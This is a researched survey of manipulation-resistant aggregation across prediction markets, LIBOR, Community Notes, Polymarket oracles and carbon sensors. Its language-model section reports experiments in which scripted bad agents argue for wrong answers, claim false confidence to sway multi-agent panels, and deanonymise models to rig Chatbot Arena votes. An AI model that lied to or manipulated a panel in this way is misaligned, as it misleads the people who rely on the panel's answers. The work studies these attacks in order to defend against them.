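A prediction market combines reports by letting people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. The price serves as a forecast. Someone who wants to distort the forecast has to buy contracts for more than they are worth or sell them for less. Robin Hanson and others have argued that this makes manipulation self-defeating, because the manipulator's losses are profits for better-informed traders.

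Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, develop the argument with a model in the style of one that Albert Kyle published in 1985. In Kyle's model some traders know what a contract is worth, others trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of all orders. The unrelated trades give the informed traders something to hide behind. Let $s$ be the typical distance between the contract's value and its starting price, and $u$ the typical net size of the unrelated trades. If $N$ traders know the value, each expects to earn

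$$\frac{s\,u}{(N+1)\sqrt N},$$

and the price leaves a share $1/(N+1)$ of the initial uncertainty (measured as variance) unresolved.

Suppose $s$ is $0.20, $u$ is 100 contracts, and finding out what the contract is worth costs $8. One informed trader earns $10, which covers the cost, but two would earn only $4.71 each. Only one trader therefore does the research, and half of the uncertainty remains. If a manipulator's unpredictable trades double $u$ to 200, two informed traders can earn $9.43 each, but three would earn only $5.77 each. A second trader then does the research, and only a third of the uncertainty remains.

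In Hanson and Oprea's model, a manipulator attracts more research only when his target price is uncertain. If everyone knows that he wants a high price, the market maker subtracts the expected push, and on average it has no effect.

Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested manipulation in a laboratory market in 2006. They paid some of the traders to push the price up, and found that the price was no less accurate. The other traders allowed for the bias by changing the prices at which they accepted offers. This fits the prediction that an expected push has no effect. It does not show that manipulators improve prices, and it could hardly have done so, because the experimenters gave traders their information for free, so nobody could respond to higher profits by doing more research.

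Later laboratory work is less reassuring. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) presents evidence against the view that prediction markets withstand manipulation. Even without manipulators, laboratory markets may combine information less well than economists had thought. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports that a classic 1988 experiment by Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder largely failed to replicate with an adequate sample. A market with somewhat different features did combine the traders' information reliably.

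### Random trades in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran the largest field test, reported in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, on Manifold, a website where users bet on thousands of questions in a currency that, at the time, they could only give to charity. In each of 817 markets, they randomly chose to buy until the price rose 5 percentage points, sell until it fell 5 points, or do nothing. The trades contained no information, so in an efficient market their effect on the price should have disappeared.

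| Time since the trades | Gap between raised and lowered markets (points) | Share of the gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

More than half of the gap remained after two months, though the estimates were less precise by then. The lowered markets were only 1.2 points below the untouched ones, a difference that could be due to chance, but the gap between raised and lowered markets was still clear.

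These results contrast with those of Colin Camerer, who placed large bets at racetracks and cancelled them before the race. The bets' effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that racegoers may broadly agree on what the odds should be, whereas traders on an unusual question may take the price as evidence. In their simulations, a market of 11 traders with very different beliefs reversed only about 40% of a 5-point push. When traders fully adopted the market price as their belief, it reversed none of the push.

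The pushes faded faster in busier markets. After a week, 33% of the gap had closed in markets with more traders than the median, compared with 17% in the others. It had closed by 47% where the forecasting website Metaculus had a forecast on the same question, and by 23% elsewhere. All five such comparisons went in the predicted direction, but only one, for trading volume in the previous 24 hours, was significant at the 5% level. Busy markets may also differ from quiet ones in other ways.

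This is weaker evidence against the subsidy argument than it first appears, because although other traders passed up most of the available profit, there was very little of it. Suppose a market is at 50% and Manifold's automated market maker holds 1,000 shares of each kind, as in Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations. Pushing the price to 55% costs about 106 units of the site's currency. Someone who is certain that 50% is right can expect to earn about 5 units by pushing it back. That is worth five US cents to a charity, so few people would research a question to earn it.

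Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, this time pushing prices by 4 points. They spent an average of $15.72 per market, which by the same calculation left about 60 cents for whoever corrected the price. The gap shrank over the six days for which they had complete data, but prices remained higher in the raised markets throughout. Among markets with recent trading, about 43% of the gap closed, compared with 51% in the first experiment, so using a convertible currency made no obvious difference.

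This leaves the subsidy argument untested where it is most plausible, in markets with enough money at stake to pay for research. Rasooly and Rozzi expect a push of a given size to last longer in such markets, because correcting it takes more capital and because other traders may assume that anyone betting so much knows something. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) finds in simulations that a rich trader with a biased view can move the price in proportion to his share of the market's capital. The effect lasts longer when others imitate or learn slowly.

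The argument also assumes that manipulators lose money. But Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found some who made large profits, mostly at the expense of small traders, by interfering with how very short contracts settled. The practice was largely absent from fifteen-minute contracts.

For most purposes, the damage in Rasooly and Rozzi's markets was small. A remaining price error of 2.8 percentage points in a random direction adds about 0.0008 to the expected squared loss of a well-calibrated forecast. Such an error matters more when a decision depends on whether the price is above some threshold, or when, unlike in these markets, the manipulator keeps trading.

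In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), subjects acted as managers who could base decisions on a market's price. They used the price too little when the market had manipulators. When they suspected manipulation but there was none, they still distrusted the price, though it was sound, and chose worse policies as a result.

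## Experiments with panels of language models

Developers often ask several language models the same question and combine the answers. These panels are also convenient for testing aggregation rules, because an experimenter can set exactly how many models give false answers.

### How often models make the same mistake

Even when every panel member is honest, voting helps only to the extent that members make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different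 companies.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives the figures needed to calculate how this affects a small panel. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judges were wrong 32.5% of the time on average, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The last column below assumes that the chance of an error varies with the difficulty of the question, following a beta distribution, and that judges err independently of each other on any given question.

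| Judges | Majority wrong if errors were independent | Majority wrong with correlation 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 24.8% | 30.5% |
| 5 | 19.8% | 29.7% |
| 9 | 13.2% | 29.1% |

A panel of three therefore removes two percentage points of error instead of nearly eight, and judges after the third add almost nothing. The real panel of nine was wrong 28.0% of the time, close to the calculated figure. The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones by the formula for correlated estimates. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

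Kohli found no easy remedy. Taking only the best judge from each company left seven judges, which were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation between judges, and weighting them by accuracy hardly helped. Some of the shared error may come from the questions, because the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and the annotators often disagreed. But even where at least 80% of them agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

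Choosing panel members for their differences helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), panels selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks. The difference was about 0.9 wrong answers per 100 questions on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and 4.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the latter, however, the diverse panels also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers and left 5.5 more questions unanswered. They avoided wrong answers mainly by failing to agree, which is still useful to someone who can then ask a human.

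A rule that picks one of the models' answers cannot be right when all of them are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 67 models all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, which limits every such rule to 94.8% accuracy. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, still failed together. On a harder set, all 67 missed the same 13 of 298 problems, about eight times as many as a statistical model with one shared factor predicted from the correlations between pairs. Pairwise figures like Kohli's can therefore understate the risk that all the models are wrong at once, although a mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

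### Counting answers and reading arguments

In many systems, one model reads what the others wrote and then decides. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave a deciding model the answers and reasons of five peers. They told some of the peers to argue for the same wrong answer. The table shows the deciding model's accuracy on questions about people of different races, taken from BBQ, a test of social bias. Each question comes with a passage that contains the answer.

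| Bad peers out of five | Qwen2.5 14B | GPT-4o | o4-mini (a reasoning model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 73% | 98% | 99% |
| 3 | 48% | 79% | 88% |
| 5 | 24% | 52% | 72% |

Ko and colleagues did not test a plain vote of the peers, but we can estimate that it would always be wrong with three or more bad peers. GPT-4o was still right 79% of the time against three. The deciding model can do better than a vote because it also has some information of its own about the question.

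With two bad peers, a vote is right whenever all three honest peers are. If the honest peers are as accurate as the same model working alone, a vote with Qwen2.5 14B would be right at least 84% of the time, and more often if the honest peers tend to err on the same questions. The model was right only 73% of the time when it read the arguments. For GPT-4o, the two methods would be about equally accurate.

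Counting votes works less well on hard questions, where honest peers give different answers and dishonest peers all give the same one. GPT-4o alone was right on 47% of science questions with ten options each. With two dishonest peers, a vote would be right between 26% and 47% of the time, depending on how much the honest peers' errors overlap. The deciding model was right 48% of the time.

Persuasion adds a weakness that voting lacks. With a single bad peer, lengthening its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy by about 10 percentage points on BBQ questions whose passage gave the answer. A vote would have counted that peer once, whatever the length of its argument. More capable bad peers also did more damage. Switching three bad peers from Qwen2.5 7B to 14B lowered a 7B deciding model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 30% to 23%. Claims of expertise and logical-sounding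 arguments misled the 14B model further but had little additional effect on the smaller one.

The results probably overstate how easily the models are misled. The prompt instructed the deciding model to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain its reasons, so some of its deference came from following instructions.

### Debate, reputation and claimed confidence

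*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of organising five agents, all running on the same commercial model. The agents took MMLU, a general knowledge exam with four options per question, so guessing would score 25%.

| Method | No bad agents | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 85.0% | 78.4% | 62.1% | 30.7% |
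| Central controller, bad agents elsewhere | 84.3% | 77.8% | 65.4% | 32.0% |
| Central controller, itself bad | 84.3% | 13.7% | – | – |
| Li and colleagues' system without reputations | 86.9% | 83.7% | 69.3% | 33.3% |
| The same system with reputations | 88.2% | 87.6% | 84.3% | 83.0% |

In the reputation system, each agent uses the model to check every message it receives. The agent keeps a running record of how often each peer's messages pass, giving recent messages more weight, and sends less work to peers with poor records. It also considers other agents' records, but only if it trusts those agents or their records are close to its own.

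The panel's score of 83% with three bad agents out of five is consistent with the one-half limit, which applies to rules that use only the reports. These agents could also check what they read against the model's own knowledge. A single copy of the model scored 81.7%, so the panel did about as well as one honest member working alone. Where the model can't judge an answer, its records of who is reliable would be of little use.

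A system that relies on its members' stated confidence is much easier to fool. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system on panels of seven in which the bad members always claimed full confidence. The paper's alternative is a version of trimmed network updates. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, drops up to three of those it rates below its own, and then revises its answer. After six rounds, the panel takes a majority vote. The ranges below cover different network layouts.

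| Test and strong model | Strong, weak and bad members | Strong members at the start | Claimed confidence | Own scoring and trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 4, 2, 1 | 68–69% | 47–50% | 72–74% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4, 2, 1 | 74–78% | 0% | 77–83% |
| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6-sol | 4, 0, 3 | 100% | 10% | 93% |

On the AIME competition problems, one lying model in a panel of seven reduced the panel's score from good to zero. A model can claim to be certain without penalty, so such claims are what economists call cheap talk.

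In the last row, a plain vote before discussion would have been right every time, because four of the seven members already had the answer. Six rounds of discussion therefore lowered accuracy slightly, even under the better method. On the other two tests, discussion under that method raised the accuracy of the weak members, so discussion has some value when honest members differ in ability.

Votes are harder to count when the answers are long texts. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) select the response closest in meaning to a sufficiently large group of the others. This rule withstood every attack they tried, including attacks tailored to it, while some attacks on existing rules always succeeded. The rule relies on most agents being honest and on honest answers resembling one another, so it will select a misconception if the honest agents share it.

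Most of the bad members in these experiments followed a fixed script, unlike a strategic source that waits until others trust it before lying. The benchmark questions also have known answers, which a capable model can often check, but people may most want a panel's advice when nobody can check it. Many of the models, such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, have since been replaced. Newer models have more knowledge to counter a bad argument with, but if the pattern that Kim and colleagues found continues, their remaining errors will also be more alike.

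### Human preferences as strategic reports

Language models also learn from panels of human annotators, who compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to fit a *reward model*, which scores each answer, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. An annotator who wants the finished model to favour a certain kind of answer is a strategic source.

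An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, cite work from 2024 showing that this training implicitly uses the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. The usual reward model assumes that the chance of preferring answer $i$ to answer $j$ depends on the difference between their rewards, $r_i-r_j$. If every pair is compared equally often, the rewards that fit the pooled data best satisfy, for every answer $i$,

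$$\sum_{j\ne i} w_{ij}=\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the share of annotators who prefer $i$ to $j$. The left side is the answer's Borda score divided by the number of annotators. Adding a term for $j=i$, which is always one half, makes the right side the same increasing function of $r_i$ for every answer. The answer with the highest Borda score therefore gets the highest reward. (A small penalty on extreme rewards, which keeps them finite, does not change the order.)

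Suppose three annotators compare four answers. Two rank them A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points if all are honest | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Points if the third annotator reports B, C, D, A | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

The third annotator makes B the winner by falsely claiming that A is worse than C and D, two answers that nobody wants, although the other two annotators prefer A to B. If the developer had compared only A and B, a majority would have chosen A, and the third annotator would have had nothing to gain by lying. In practice, such lies are harder to plan because annotators seldom know what the others prefer or which answers will be compared. But a group that dislikes one kind of answer could still mark it down in every comparison.

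Gibbard's theorem rules out a general remedy when annotators may rank three or more answers in any order. A median still works if annotators disagree about a single quantity, such as how cautious the model should be, and each prefers results closer to her own ideal. The developer would estimate each annotator's ideal level separately and train towards the median. But this requires enough comparisons from each person and a record of who made them, and it ignores how strongly people feel. It also loses some accuracy, as the median usually does.

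Another approach is to make honest reporting a goal of training. An and Du review such methods for auctions, where a neural network learns who should win and what they should pay. One method searches for each bidder's most profitable lie and penalises the network for what the bidder would gain from it. This works for many kinds of auction, but the search takes a lot of computation at every training step, and the guarantee is weaker if the search misses profitable lies. Some networks that seemed safe in training failed when researchers searched more thoroughly. Another method builds the network so that bidders can't gain by lying. This gives a firmer guarantee, but it restricts what the network can learn, and the guarantee holds only if the network's assumptions about the bidders are right.

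These auctions charge bidders according to what they report, so a bidder who exaggerates may have to pay more. Annotators usually pay nothing for exaggerating their preferences, so the methods would need some substitute for this charge to discourage exaggeration in preference training.

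## Manipulation of systems in use

In a working system, manipulators choose their own methods, and success can be worth millions. There are public records of disputes over manipulation of LIBOR and the prediction market Polymarket. For Community Notes and the main leaderboard of language models, the evidence comes from simulated attacks.

### LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Contracts worth some $400 trillion once referred to it, according to the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024). Every working day, each bank on a panel reported the rate at which it thought it could borrow. For the dollar rate, the calculation agent took 16 submissions, discarded the four highest and four lowest, and averaged the other eight.

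This is a $k$-truncated mean with $k=4$, so four dishonest banks could not push the rate outside the range of the honest submissions. But even one bank could move it within that range. Suppose seven banks submit 4.00%, 4.01%, 4.02%, 4.03%, 4.04%, 4.05% and 4.06%, and the agent discards the lowest and the highest. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

| What one bank does | Published rate | Change (basis points) |
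|---|---|---|
| Nothing; all are honest | 4.030% | – |
| The middle bank submits 4.05% | 4.034% | +0.4 |
| The middle bank submits 4.10% | 4.036% | +0.6 |
| The lowest bank submits 4.10% | 4.040% | +1.0 |
| The highest bank submits 4.10% | 4.030% | 0 |

When a bank falsely submits 4.10%, the agent discards that figure, but the rate can still rise because 4.06%, which would otherwise have been discarded as too high, now counts towards the average. Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, describe the belief that a single bank could not manipulate the rate as a common misconception. On 29 June 2012, the bank with the lowest submission of the seven on the Australian dollar panel could have raised the rate by 0.8 basis points just by matching the highest submission.

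They repeated this calculation for every day from January 2005 to June 2012, moving the lowest one or three submissions to the top.

| Three-month rate | Banks in June 2012 | Average effect of one bank | Average effect of three banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar LIBOR | 7 | 1.13 | 3.47 |
| US dollar LIBOR | 18 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| Euribor, a similar rate for euros | 43 | 0.17 | 0.54 |

The effect of manipulation depends on how far apart the honest submissions are. Three banks could have moved the dollar rate by 0.16 basis points on average before July 2007, but by 2.15 afterwards, when the financial crisis had made banks' borrowing costs less alike. Using the median would have reduced the effect by about a third, because real submissions bunch in the middle. It would not have helped in the seven-bank example, where the submissions are evenly spaced.

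Banks had two reasons to misreport. The first was that their traders held contracts whose value depended on the rate. The *Final Notice* (2012) on Barclays from the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's regulator, reports at least 173 requests for particular dollar submissions between 2005 and 2009. The regulator compared 111 of them with what the bank then submitted. About 70% of the submissions were consistent with the request, 14% were not, and the rest were unclear. Some would have matched by chance, but the submitters' replies leave little doubt that they often tried to help.

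In March 2006 one trader asked for a very low three-month submission because his desk had about $80 billion of contracts resetting the following Monday. Ideally, he wanted Barclays "kicked out" of the average, so he evidently understood how discarded submissions work. That Monday, the submitter told another trader that he was going for 90 (4.90%), although he should be posting 91. Lowering one submission by a basis point lowers an average of eight by at most an eighth of a basis point, which is worth up to $250,000 in three months' interest on $80 billion.

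Traders also sought help outside their own banks. According to the FSA's *Final Notice* on the Royal Bank of Scotland, one of the bank's traders paid a brokerage firm more than £12,000 through two sham trades to gain influence with brokers.

The second reason was reputation. The administrator published each bank's submission under the bank's name, and a high submission suggested that other banks were reluctant to lend to that bank. The FSA found that managers at Barclays told submitters to go lower after journalists had asked whether the bank was in trouble. Barclays believed its rivals were already submitting rates that were too low.

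Bonaldi (2023), in *Motives and Consequences of Libor Strategic Reporting*, estimated how much each motive distorted the dollar rate. His model assumes that over several months all the banks had the same average borrowing cost, and that each bank's own daily fluctuations had a mean equal to their median. It attributes departures from this pattern to the two motives. The estimates are lower bounds on the distortion.

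| Period | Average amount by which LIBOR was too low (basis points) |
|---|---|
| September 2005 to September 2007 | 0.6, very weak evidence |
| September 2007 to Lehman Brothers' collapse in September 2008 | about 2 |
| The rest of 2008 | 22 (25 in the paper's abstract) |
| February 2009 to December 2010 | 7 to 8 |

Most of the distortion came from banks trying to look creditworthy. Truncation offers little protection against this, because nearly all the banks biased their submissions downward and the ones in the middle were too low as well.

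The traders' requests, which feature most in the regulators' evidence, seem to have had little effect on the average level of the rate. But traders wanted a high rate on some days and a low one on others, so their successes would partly cancel out in a two-year average. Each success still cost money to whoever was on the other side of the contract that day.

Nobody can observe what LIBOR would have been with honest banks, so these figures depend on the model. Its first assumption is hard to accept for late 2008, when lenders trusted some banks much more than others. When Bonaldi dropped it and used outside measures of borrowing costs instead, reputation remained the main motive in most periods. His original estimate, which uses only the banks' submissions, also lies between two such measures on 85% of days after early June 2008.

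The submissions alone could hardly have been enough to convict anyone. Eisl and colleagues found that banks' submissions regularly moved from one end of the panel's range to the other from one day to the next, so a jump caused by manipulation looked like any other. Investigators relied on emails, messages and recorded calls, and would have learned much less about traders who only spoke to the submitter in person.

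Even with the emails, courts disagreed about what counted as a false submission. A bank that could borrow at anything from 4.90% to 4.92% might submit the figure that suited its traders and still believe it. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of two former traders, Tom Hayes and Carlo Palombo. *Supreme Court Judgment & Central Legal Errors* (2025), by the barristers' chambers 5SAH, explains that the trial judges had wrongly told juries that a submission influenced by trading interests could not be a genuine assessment, when the juries should have decided that themselves.

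By 2015 banks had paid more than $9 billion in fines and settlements. From April 2013 the administrator waited three months before publishing individual submissions, which weakened banks' reputational motive to misreport. But banks had largely stopped making the unsecured loans that LIBOR described, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the FSA's successors, gives as a reason for ending LIBOR.

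The last LIBOR rates appeared on 30 September 2024. The main replacements are SOFR for dollars and SONIA for sterling, which are calculated from actual overnight loans. SOFR is a median and SONIA a truncated mean, both weighted by loan size. The inputs have therefore changed more than the rules for combining them. To move either rate, a bank now has to trade at a bad price, which costs more than submitting a false figure.

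### Community Notes

In the social network X's Community Notes program, volunteers can write a short note under a misleading post, and other volunteers rate it. The system selects notes that people who usually disagree agree are helpful, because a simple majority would let the larger political group decide which notes appear. Meta, TikTok and Google now have similar systems.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain the core of the method. A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The system predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

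$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_u$ is how generous the user is. The user's position $f_u$ and the note's slant $f_n$ are numbers on a single scale, which usually turns out to run from political left to right. The product $f_u f_n$ accounts for people liking notes that suit their side. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's quality score. The algorithm chooses all these values to fit the ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty on large values. X shows a note only if its $i_n$ is above about 0.40 and the note passes some further checks.

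In a simple example with no penalty, $\mu+i_u=0.17$ for every user. Ninety users at position 0.4 rate a note helpful, and ten at −0.4 rate it unhelpful. The formula fits these ratings exactly with a slant of 1.25 and a quality score of 0.33, so the note stays hidden despite 90% approval. If five of the ten users at −0.4 had rated it helpful, the quality score would have been 0.58, and the note would have been shown.

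An attacker can get the same score with ten fake accounts at −0.4 that all rate the note helpful, because half the raters on that side would then approve of it. Getting the accounts to that position is difficult because the system infers positions from past ratings, so each account has to rate old notes as a real person at −0.4 would. An attacker can earn trust under the Influence Limiter in much the same way.

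Selvam and colleagues simulated this attack on X's published data. They trained a small model to predict a note's slant and quality from its text, and used the predictions to choose each false account's ratings. After 100 ratings each, 100 accounts had spread out between −0.4 and 0.4. The researchers then calculated how many recent notes an attacker could push above the threshold with fewer than ten ratings.

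| Notes with a quality score below | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (every note below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The attack therefore works mainly on mediocre notes and doesn't work on the worst ones. It would cost about $30, nearly all of it for ten phone numbers to verify the accounts.

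They also found that rating a note unhelpful can raise its score. If everyone who likes a note is at −0.5 on the scale, and one person at −1 rates it unhelpful, the system infers that the note appeals more to people further towards the other side, so it predicts a higher rating in the middle, where nobody has rated it.

These calculations cover only the core formula. X also looks for accounts that often rate the same notes, and requires helpful ratings from both sides. That requirement hardly hinders this attack, because the attacker deliberately places false accounts on both sides. A note that appears also gets new ratings from real users, which may cause it to be hidden again.

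Before publishing, the researchers and X added a defence that separates ratings X asked for from ratings users chose to give. The system recalculates each note's score from the requested ratings alone, and keeps the note hidden if the new score differs too much from the original. If X asked a random 1% of users, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts to get enough of them into the sample. That would raise the cost to about $3,000, which a company or government could still afford, although so many accounts would be harder to hide. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes, but outsiders can check their results because X publishes its code and ratings. Attackers can use the same data.

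*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes a different formula that gives less weight to people whose ratings provide little information about quality. In one test, 1,000 of 172,780 active raters voted by party, at random or always "helpful". These attackers received, on average, less than half the weight of an honest rater. Accounts that imitate thoughtful users, like those of Selvam and colleagues, should be harder to detect this way.

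### Leaderboards of language models

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site fits a score to each model with the same formula that reward models use. A high rank is good publicity, so developers have a reason to vote for their own models.

Hiding the names prevents this only if voters can't recognise a model by its style. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a simple word-counting program determined with about 95% accuracy whether an answer came from a given model. The researchers then used the site's past votes to simulate an attacker who votes only when the target model appears.

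| Change in rank | False votes needed | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| First to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Fourth to fifth | 163 | 10,000 |

The attacker has to ask so many questions because each of the 129 models appears in only about one conversation in 65. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) shows that a few hundred votes can be enough if the attacker also votes when the target is absent, for example against the target's closest rivals.

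Without any defences, the first attack would cost about $440, the price of building the detector. The site already limited how fast people could vote, blocked bots and discarded votes from conversations in which a model's reply included its name. After the researchers reported the problem in August 2024, the site began adding logins and tests to tell people from bots. It could also reject repeated questions or give them less weight. An attacker would then need a new question and detector each time, at about $2.20, so moving from second to first would cost about $99,000.

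The operator can also look for users whose votes differ from everyone else's. An attacker can avoid detection by copying the public ranking whenever the target is absent. The researchers propose publishing a slightly altered ranking so that anyone who copies it can be detected. Larger alterations catch attackers more quickly but make the ranking less useful to honest readers.

In January 2025 the operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking. This is only weak evidence that there had been none, because an attacker who took these precautions would look much like an ordinary user.

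### Contracts that settle by vote

On Polymarket, people bet on real events through contracts on a blockchain. A program pays the winners, so someone has to report the outcome to it. Polymarket uses a service called UMA to get these reports.

1. Anyone can propose an outcome, and puts down a deposit.
2. If nobody objects within a set period, between two hours and two days, the outcome stands. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives the share of disputed proposals as about 1.5%.
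3. If somebody objects, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote by sealed ballot, with more tokens giving more votes. Those who vote for the losing answer forfeit some of their tokens.

The penalty encourages voters to agree with the majority, as do the crude payments that some other oracles use. Token holders do best by telling the truth if they expect most of the others to do so, but by voting for a false answer if they expect a few large holders to impose it.

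In March 2025 this fear became real in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The market settled as "yes", although the two countries did not sign a deal until the end of April. According to a news report cited in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026), Polymarket called this an unprecedented "governance attack" by a large token holder. It is impossible to tell from the votes how many voters believed there was a deal and how many only wanted to be on the winning side.

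UMA is meant to be protected because buying enough tokens to control a vote would cost more than an attacker could gain. But people who already own the tokens don't have to buy them. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of such markets, five accounts held 45.6% of the votes and thirteen held more than 65%, enough to pass a result. A successful attack could also lower the token's price, making the next attack cheaper. Token holders still decided Polymarket's disputes in October 2026, as *Whether Is Not When* (2026) describes.

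### When the thing measured is false

Even a panel of accurate sources can't protect against someone who tampers with what it measures. Landowners can earn carbon credits by storing carbon in their soil, and instruments estimate the amount from the light that the soil reflects. Most of these estimates are higher when the soil is dry. A landowner who dries a field before the inspection can therefore be paid for carbon that isn't there, even though every instrument measures the reflected light correctly.

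Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, describe the reading of instrument $i$ as

$$Y_i=\theta+\alpha_i s+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\theta$ is the true amount of carbon, $s$ is the strength of the manipulation, $\alpha_i$ is the instrument's sensitivity to it and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. They trained eight models on 37,280 European soil samples to act as the instruments, and compared eight rules for combining their estimates. In the last column, the manipulation is strong enough to double the reading of the most sensitive model.

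| Rule | Typical error with an honest landowner | Average over-crediting after manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weighted by accuracy | 24% | 57% |
| Mean without outliers | 28% | 56% |
| Comparison with peers | 31% | 56% |
| Median | 28% | 55% |
| Mean weighted by peer scores | 25% | 54% |
| Plain mean | 25% | 53% |
| Agreement between outputs | 49% | 31% |
| Song and colleagues' rule | 57% | −1% |

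Taking the median and removing outliers both fail because they rely on most readings being honest, and here the manipulation affects all of them. Adding reporters would not correct the standard rules either. The plain mean over-credits by 53% because the average sensitivity of the eight models is 0.53. A thousand reporters with the same mix of models would have the same average sensitivity, so using them would remove only the random error.

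Peer prediction doesn't solve the problem by itself. If drying the soil raises every reading by 10 units, the reporters agree as closely as before and receive the same payments.

Song and colleagues' rule compares instruments that respond differently to manipulation. Suppose one instrument has a sensitivity of 1 and another 0.2, and there is no random error. If they read 30 and 22, the field must contain 20 units of carbon, with a manipulation of 10. If both had a sensitivity of 1 and read 30, the field could contain 30 units with no manipulation, or 20 units with a manipulation of 10. Song and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on the reports can deter the landowner from manipulating in the second case, unless it sometimes pays less for more carbon.

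The rule removes the bias, but because real instruments are noisy, its typical error is 57% even when the landowner is honest, more than twice that of the plain mean. It is also poor at detecting manipulation. When the manipulation is half as large as the true amount of carbon, increasing the number of reporters from three to twenty raises the chance of detection only from 10% to 17%.

A buyer could instead use the more accurate weighted mean and require a deposit that the landowner loses if the readings look suspicious. On a typical hectare, a 20% manipulation would earn the landowner an extra $483. The deposit would have to be about $17,800 to deter this, because the chance of catching it is close to the 5% chance of accusing an honest landowner.

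The study does not show that landowners do this. Song and colleagues used known properties of water to calculate the effect of moisture, because no public dataset has measurements of the same soils wet and dry. A landowner might also find another treatment that affects all the instruments equally, which their rule could not detect. A separate moisture sensor could correct the readings before anyone combines them, as long as the landowner can't tamper with that too.
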